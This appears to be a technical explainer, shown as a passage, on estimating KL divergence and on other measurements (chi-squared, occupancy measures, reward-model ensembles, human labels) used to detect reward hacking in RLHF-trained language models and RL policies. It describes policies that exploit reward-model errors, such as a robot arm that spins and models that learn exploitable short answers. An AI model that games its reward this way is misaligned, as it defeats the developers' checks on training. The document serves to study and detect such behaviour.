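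Amini and colleagues' Rao-Blackwellized estimator can have a larger variance than k1. They thought they had proved that it never does, but Re and colleagues found a counterexample with two-token responses. The policy generates "ax" or "bx", each half the time. The reference generates each of them a quarter of the time and "bz" half the time. Both of the policy's responses have a density ratio of 2, so k1 always gives log 2, or 0.69 nats. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.14 for "ax" and 1.24 for "bx". In k1, the low log-ratio of the first token in "bx" offsets the high log-ratio of the second. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator loses this offset because it replaces the first token's log-ratio with the average over "a" and "b".

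Such cases are uncommon in practice. The k1 estimator had the lower variance on 1.5% of all prompts and on 12.3% of the prompts for Tülu 3. On the affected prompts, Re and colleagues could usually get a lower variance than k1 by mixing the two estimators with a fitted weight.

### Behaviours that the sample misses

A KL estimate can have a small standard error even if the sample misses some of what the policy does. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of the policy's responses, there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that a sample of 500 contains no example of it. A developer would need about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

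The KL estimate looks equally stable whether or not the sample contains the behaviour, so it is of little use as a warning. If the reference shows the behaviour with a probability of 10⁻¹², the behaviour adds 0.02 nats to the true KL. One example among 500 responses has a log-ratio of 20.7, which raises the k1 average by 0.04 nats. This increase is well within the standard error of 0.16 in the film-review experiment.

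Suppose a behaviour appears in 1 in 1,000 responses and the reward model overrates it by 10 points. This raises the average error by only 0.01 points, but the error may grow during training. A run that samples 100,000 responses will include the behaviour about 100 times and reinforce it each time, even if a separate evaluation of 500 responses contains no examples of it.

A rare behaviour can also make the KL estimate badly wrong. Kwa and colleagues found a high-scoring token sequence with a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence 0.1% of the time would have 1.3 nats of KL from it alone. A sample of 500 responses would miss the sequence 61% of the time, so the estimate would leave out all 1.3 nats, and nothing in the sample would reveal the gap. In the other 39% of cases, the sequence would appear at least once and add 2.7 nats or more to the estimate.

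### More prompts or more responses?

The standard errors in the film-review experiment measure the variation from sampling new responses to the same 512 prompts. Using different prompts adds further error. Tang and colleagues separate the two sources and point out that sampling more responses per prompt cannot make up for having too few prompts. For a fixed total number of responses, their error bound is lowest with one response per prompt.

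For rare behaviours, it can make a large difference whether the samples cover many prompts or repeat a few. Suppose a policy misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, but does so every time on that prompt. With one response to each of 500 random prompts, the chance of missing the behaviour is 61%. With ten responses to each of 50 random prompts, it is 95%.

A second response to the same prompt can take less compute than a response to a new prompt, because the model has already processed the prompt. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend (c_prompt/c_response)^(2/3) responses per prompt, where c_prompt is the compute needed to process a new prompt and c_response is the compute needed to generate one response. If processing the prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, the formula gives four responses. It minimizes a bound on the average error, so a developer searching for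 rare behaviours may prefer more prompts.

### What the exact next-token sum includes

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator sums over every possible next token, so it can include part of a rare behaviour's contribution to the KL even when no sampled response shows that behaviour. How much it includes depends on where in the response the behaviour departs from the reference policy.

A behaviour might begin with an unusual first token, which the policy uses in 0.1% of responses and the reference uses in one in a million. After that token, the two models continue identically. The token-level KL at the first position is 0.0059 nats. The estimator includes this value for every sampled response, whichever token the response opens with, so it captures the behaviour's whole contribution to the KL.

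If both models instead use the opening token 0.1% of the time, but the policy follows it with text that has probability e^(−20) under the reference, the token-level KL at the first position is zero. The 20 nats from the text that follows appear only in responses that begin with that token, so the estimator misses this behaviour as often as k1 does.

Even in the first case, the contribution is far too small to notice in a total of several nats. The estimator also doesn't produce the rare response, so nobody can check whether the reward model scores it correctly.

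Next-token probabilities are more useful when a developer knows what to look for. Re and colleagues estimated how often GPT-2 writes particular sequences of words. At each position in 4,000 sampled texts, they calculated the probability that the sequence would come next. This gave estimates for every sequence of seven or more tokens in their test, although none of those sequences appeared in a separate set of 4 million samples. A developer could estimate the frequency of a known exploit phrase in the same way, but the method doesn't find new ones.

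### Clipping removes the most informative responses

Developers often limit each response's log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ so that a few extreme values don't destabilize training. Tang and colleagues show that this *clipping* can bias the average log-ratio by as much as

E_π[max(|log(π/π_ref)| − τ, 0)],

the average amount by which log-ratios exceed the limit. More data doesn't reduce this bias, because even an infinite sample gives the average of the clipped values rather than the KL.

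The bias is greatest for policies that exploit a rare error. Policies A and B from the earlier comparison have the same KL, but only A exploits a rare class of overrated responses. With a limit of 5, their estimates are very different:

| Policy | Log-ratios | KL | Average with a limit of 5 | Average reward model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.5 for a tenth of responses, −0.1 for the rest | 1.06 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
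| B | 1.06 for every response | 1.06 | 1.06 | below 0.00003 |

Clipping makes the harmful policy look closer to the reference than the harmless one and weakens the KL penalty on the exploit. If A gave only overrated responses, its KL would be 13.8 nats, but its clipped average would be 5 nats.

Lowering the limit τ reduces noise but increases bias. To balance the two, Tang and colleagues derive a rule for the share of log-ratios to clip, which falls as the evaluation grows. With one response per prompt and 95% confidence, the rule clips about 26% of the log-ratios for 500 prompts and 6% for 10,000. The share would reach 0.1% only at about 35 million prompts. At any realistic size, the rule would therefore clip the most extreme log-ratios, including those of a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of responses and is almost impossible under the reference.

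The rule makes sense for keeping the estimated training objective close to the true one. To detect distribution shift, a developer needs the unclipped log-ratios, and can record them even if training uses the clipped ones. In the example with a probability of 10⁻¹², the single response with a log-ratio of 20.7 barely changes the average, but it would stand out in a list of the largest values.

### Accurate values and wrong gradients

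An unbiased KL estimate can still give the wrong gradient in training, as Shah and colleagues show in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. If a developer adds the KL estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the first effect. For k1, that part of the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference. Subtracting k1 from the reward instead gives the correct gradient when the responses come from the current policy. Shah and colleagues tested both placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with checkable answers. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, but some runs became unstable with k1 in the loss. Per-token k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at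 every penalty weight tested. In the loss, where GRPO uses it, k3 was stable despite its biased gradient. However, with a penalty weight of 0.05, Qwen solved 61.3% of the problems in a standard test using k3 in the loss, compared with 64.0% using k1 in the reward.

Noise in the gradient also affects the trained policy. Amini and colleagues derived a Rao-Blackwellized gradient and trained 18 film-review policies with it, using different penalty weights, and another 18 with the ordinary k1 gradient. Of the policies that no other policy beat on both reward and KL, 76% came from the Rao-Blackwellized group. Among those with a KL below 5 nats, 95% did.

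## Which other measurements reveal what KL misses?

Some other measurements of the two policies can show whether optimization has made very rare responses common, but not whether the reward model misjudges those responses. Disagreement among several reward models is some evidence of such errors, but measuring them directly requires new labels on the optimized policy's responses.

The earlier policies A and B make a good test because both have a KL of 1.06 nats, but only A exploits an error in the reward model. A raises the probability of a class of overrated responses from one in a million to 10%, while B always opens with a common greeting. Policy C makes the same increase for a different one-in-a-million class, such as answers written as sonnets, which the reward model scores correctly.

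| Policy | KL(π‖π_ref) | 1 + χ² | Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.06 | 10,001 | 0.105 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.06 | 2.87 | infinite | below 0.00003 |
| C | 1.06 | 10,001 | 0.105 | 0.00001 |

Chi-squared divergence and forward KL both separate A from B. They cannot separate A from C, and neither can any other divergence based only on the density ratios, because A and C have the same ratios in the same proportions.

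### A chi-squared penalty in preference training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build chi-squared divergence into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO treats β·log w as a response's reward, where w is the density ratio π/π_ref. Their method, χPO, replaces log w with w + log w. For each comparison between a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, it maximizes

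log σ(β·[w₊ + log w₊] − β·[w₋ + log w₋]),

after limiting the difference inside σ to a fixed range.

In effect, this penalizes both chi-squared divergence and KL. The chi-squared part counters overoptimization. The KL part is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula that converts a policy into a reward no longer holds. Any positive weight on the KL part is enough to prevent this.

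The term added to KL in the mixed penalty limits how much more likely a rare response can become. If rewards span a range R, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the largest factor is roughly 1 + R/β.

Policy A, for example, is the ideal KL-penalized policy when β is 0.86 and the reward model overrates the class by 10 points but scores all other responses equally. With the same β, the mixed penalty would raise the class from one in a million to only about 10 in a million, and the average error would be 0.0001 instead of Policy A's 1.0. The mixed penalty restrains common responses less. If a class with a 34.8% share correctly receives one extra point, its share rises to 63% under the KL penalty and 48% under the mixed penalty. But the mixed penalty would hold back a rare response just as strongly if its 10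 extra points were correct.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable β and n comparisons between responses sampled from π_ref, χPO's true reward falls short of that of any policy π° by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C = 1 + χ²(π°‖π_ref). Theorists call this a single-policy concentrability guarantee because it depends only on how well the data covers π°. The corresponding guarantee for methods such as DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

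The theorem is more useful for showing how data needs grow than for calculating them. Its constant increases exponentially with the reward range, and the best β depends on C, which varies with the choice of π°. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, the paper proves that no method can offer this kind of guarantee.

The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and GPT-4o to judge the summaries. The table shows win rates against a baseline, averaged over three random seeds.

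| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard settings in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO's main benefit is that it tolerates long training and a small β much better. Part of this benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because χPO also kept the policy at a much lower KL for the same β. The experiment doesn't compare the two methods at equal KL, so it can't show that χPO reduces error for a given KL.

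### Why chi-squared divergence is hard to estimate

χPO uses the density ratio of each response in its dataset and never has to estimate the divergence itself. A developer who wants to monitor chi-squared divergence does have to estimate it. The quantity 1 + χ² is the average of w over responses from π, so it needs no extra model calls once the log-ratios are available, but a few huge ratios can dominate the average.

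The table shows how quickly this becomes a problem for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. It gives the number of samples needed for a standard error of 10%, with KL estimated from plain log-ratios.

| KL (nats) | 1 + χ² | Samples for KL | Samples for 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 200 | 640 |
| 2 | 55 | 100 | 5,400 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 40 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 485 million | 20 | 49 billion |

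At 10 nats, most of the average ratio comes from samples with log-ratios near 30. Typical log-ratios are between 5 and 15, so a batch of a few hundred samples almost certainly contains none near 30, and the estimate is far too low. The problem may be milder or more severe for real policies. Log-ratios above about 88 also give ratios too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Plotting the distribution of log-ratios avoids these problems. A tenth of policy A's responses have a log-ratio of 11.5, so a few dozen samples are enough to distinguish A from B. C's plot, however, would look identical to A's.

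### Comparing the states that a policy visits

Two policies can have the same KL from the reference at every step and still lead an agent or robot to very different places. Suppose the reference policy moves left or right with equal probability for 1,000 steps. One policy moves right 55% of the time at every step. Another alternates between 55% and 45%. Both have a KL of 0.005 nats per step and 5 nats in total. But the first policy ends up 100 positions to the right on average, over three standard deviations from the reference policy's average, while the second averages zero.

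An occupancy measure captures this difference. It is the distribution of states, or state-action pairs, that a policy visits over time, usually with less weight on later steps. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare penalties on occupancy measures with the usual penalties on action probabilities. In one simulation, a policy controls insulin doses for patients with diabetes, and its proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses barely change the action probabilities, but over time they push blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

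The next table shows each method's median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty weight for that method. Higher is better. The occupancy columns cover states and actions together.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
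| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In insulin dosing, nearly all the improvement came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions. In the tomato task, a small grid simulation, switching from KL to chi-squared divergence mattered more. Occupancy and action penalties are identical for a language model that gives a single response, because that response is its only action. Chi-squared divergence did slightly better than KL in the language model test, but the difference was smaller than the variation in KL's results between seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty weights using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

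They also derive a lower bound on true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over what the reference policy visits, and let g be the rise in the average proxy reward, in standard deviations under the reference policy. The true reward, in its own standard deviations, then rises by at least

(g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r,

where χ² compares the occupancy measures. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward that is consistent with r, which gives a sharper bound:

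r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

If r is 0.8, g is 2 and χ² is 5, the first bound guarantees a rise of 0.82 standard deviations and the second a rise of 1.0. Both depend on r, which a developer must estimate from labels. If a sample of 10,000 responses contains none from A's overrated class, the correlation looks perfect and the penalty for distance disappears. Liu and colleagues also note that a correlation under the reference policy does not limit the true reward in states that policy never visits.

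### A learned estimate of KL can fail

Occupancy measures rarely have a formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the two policies' states and actions. Its output estimates the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures. The researchers keep updating the discriminator as the policy changes, which adds a second training process to every run.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tried a similar penalty without these updates, and it didn't help. They trained simulated robot arms with rewards learned from up to 52,326 comparisons. The learned rewards predicted 93% to 98% of held-out preferences, but optimizing them often produced useless behaviour:

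| Task | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm, for instance, folded up and spun, because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

The discriminator compared the policy's behaviour with the reward model's training data, so it estimated the distance that matters most for reward model error. The estimate, which added the KLs in both directions, rose sharply in one failure. When the reward model for the feeding task had no information about where the food was, the policy spilled the food and succeeded only 4% of the time. The estimate was 45.7 nats, compared with 4.7 when the reward model had full information.

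Tien and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the estimated KL from the reward. They tried weights from 0.01 to 10, and none improved performance. They attributed this to training exploiting the discriminator's errors as well as the reward model's. The discriminator was frozen, so it couldn't adapt to new behaviour. The same problem could affect any penalty that depends on another learned model, but the result isn't evidence against the usual KL penalty for language models, which uses exact probabilities for each sampled response.

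### Forward and reverse KL together

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show what the two directions of KL reveal when training makes a nearly unseen behaviour common. Suppose a policy moves a share ε of its probability to a new kind of response and otherwise behaves like the reference. Every response then keeps at least 1 − ε of its original probability, so forward KL can't exceed −log(1 − ε), however unusual the new responses are. If they have a total probability of q under the reference, and q is below ε, reverse KL is at least

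ε·log(ε/q) − ε.

For policy A, forward KL is at most 0.105 nats and reverse KL is at least 1.05 nats. If the overrated class were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the upper limit on forward KL would not change, but the minimum reverse KL would rise to 2.44 nats. Policy B shows the opposite pattern because it has stopped giving 65% of the reference policy's responses. A high reverse KL with a low forward KL therefore suggests new behaviour, and the opposite suggests lost behaviour.

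The gap between forward and reverse KL can be more informative than either value alone. In a simulation with normal distributions, Li and colleagues added a new mode with 5% probability, six standard deviations from the reference's centre. Forward KL was 0.05 nats and reverse KL was 0.70. When the rest of the distribution also shifted by one standard deviation, the values rose to 0.53 and 1.16, but the gap hardly changed. The shift alone would have produced 0.48 in both directions. A change in how varied the responses are can also create a gap, so a gap doesn't prove that a new mode exists.

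They also trained language models for 300 steps on one reward at a time, either for correct answers or for something easy to exploit. These rewards were automatic checks, not learned reward models. The table shows how many times higher the KL per token was with the exploitable reward than with the reward for correctness.

| Exploitable reward | Reverse, Qwen3-1.7B | Forward, Qwen3-1.7B | Reverse, Qwen3-4B | Forward, Qwen3-4B |
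|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 12.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Negative answers | 23.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Fast programs | 11.9 | 5.2 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Programs that exit at once | 16.2 | 5.2 | 20.6 | 13.2 |

Reverse KL was higher for the exploitable reward every time, while forward KL sometimes showed no difference or the wrong order. But the result for short answers probably depends on measuring KL per token. The smaller model's reverse KL was 3.47 nats per token with the exploitable reward and 0.29 with the reward for correctness. If the responses were 9 and 300 tokens long, respectively, the totals would be 31 and 87 nats per response, which reverses the order.

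Forward KL requires responses from the reference policy, but a developer can sample them once and reuse them at every checkpoint. Forward and reverse KL together still don't distinguish the exploit in A from the sonnets in C.

### Disagreement between reward models

Measurements from the reward models can sometimes separate A from C. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) train five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differ only in the initial weights of their output layers and the order of the training data. Where the data doesn't determine the score, these differences can lead the models to disagree.

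One of their methods uses the lowest of the five scores. Another uses the mean score minus λ times the variance between the models. Suppose one model scores A's class 10 points too high and the other four score it correctly. The mean error is then 2 and the variance is 16. With λ = 0.5, the class scores 6 points too low instead of 10 points too high, so the error no longer leads optimization to favour it. If all five models agree about sonnets, C gets no such penalty.

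The experiments show that disagreement among reward models can provide information that KL lacks. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 44-million-parameter reward models, and in some runs they added noise by reversing a quarter of the training labels. With best-of-12,500 sampling, every method had the same KL by the usual formula, 8.4 nats. But ensembles reached gold scores up to about 30% higher than single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The two methods that penalize disagreement showed no overoptimization, while averaging the five scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

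In reinforcement learning, ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold score.

Like the pair of reward models Bai and colleagues compared, an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. If all five models overrate A's class by 10 points, the variance is zero and the lowest score is still 10 points too high. Li and colleagues cite Eisenstein and others (2024) for the finding that ensemble members share systematic errors, so ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

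Five reward models take about five times as much compute to train and run as one, although the compute-heavy pretraining happens only once. Reward model scores have no fixed zero point, so a developer should subtract each model's average score for reference responses to a prompt before comparing the models.

### Distance in the reward model's features

A single reward model can also indicate when a response is unfamiliar. Its last layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features, φ. Let m and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of these features over the labelled responses. The distance of a new response from the labelled data is then

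D = √((φ − m)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(φ − m)).

If the error is also a weighted sum of the features, the error on any response differs from the average on the labelled data by at most D·σ_e, where σ_e is the error's standard deviation on that data. A response with D = 20 could therefore have an error 20 standard deviations above average, though its error might also be zero.

Measuring this distance takes little extra compute, because the reward model already produces the features when it scores a response. It also works for human-written training data, for which nobody can calculate KL(π‖μ). And unlike KL, it doesn't depend on how rare a response's exact wording is. Theory for linear models supports using features. Huang and colleagues note that earlier guarantees for such models depend on how well the data covers the features, a weaker requirement than covering individual responses.

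However, the error may not be a weighted sum of the features. If the reward model can't distinguish a false claim from a true one, the two claims may have nearly the same features, and D will be small for both. Conversely, policy C's sonnets may be far from the labelled data even though the reward model scores them correctly.

### Labels on the policy's own responses

Only a comparison with the true reward distinguishes A from C in every case. A developer can make this comparison by sampling responses from the optimized policy and asking people to judge them. The reweighting by Ackermann and colleagues uses old comparisons more effectively, but it provides no new judgements of the policy's current responses.

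The worse of two reward models can even score better against labels on the original data. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues trained one reward model on noisy preferences and another on perfect ones, then compared each with the true reward using EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions. The model trained on noisy preferences was closer to the true reward on the reward models' training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that occurred during optimization (0.164 against 0.130).

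The number of labels needed depends mainly on how often the failure occurs. For a 95% chance that a random sample contains at least one example, the sample must have the following size:

| Share of responses with the failure | Responses to label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

These numbers assume that a label reveals the failure whenever it occurs, but preference labels are less informative. Suppose all responses are equally good, and people compare policy A's responses with reference responses. The reward model predicts that A will win 55% of the comparisons, because it expects the overrated tenth to win almost every time, but people prefer A only 50% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level requires about 800 comparisons, or about 3,100 if a quarter of the labels are wrong, as in the noisy runs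 by Coste and colleagues.

The cheaper measurements can greatly reduce this number by showing which responses to label. All of A's overrated responses have a log-ratio of 11.5, so a developer can select them without knowing that anything is wrong. The reward model predicts that these responses win close to 100% of comparisons, or 75% after allowing for the wrong labels. About 25 comparisons are enough to distinguish that from the actual win rate of 50%. The same test on policy C would show that the sonnets aren't overrated if people liked them as much as the reward model predicts. Some labels should still go to randomly chosen responses, because a bias such as a preference for length can affect responses with ordinary log-ratios.

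Finding an error doesn't guarantee that retraining will remove it. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled 10 new trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the older data, and updated the reward model and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model's test error was very low.
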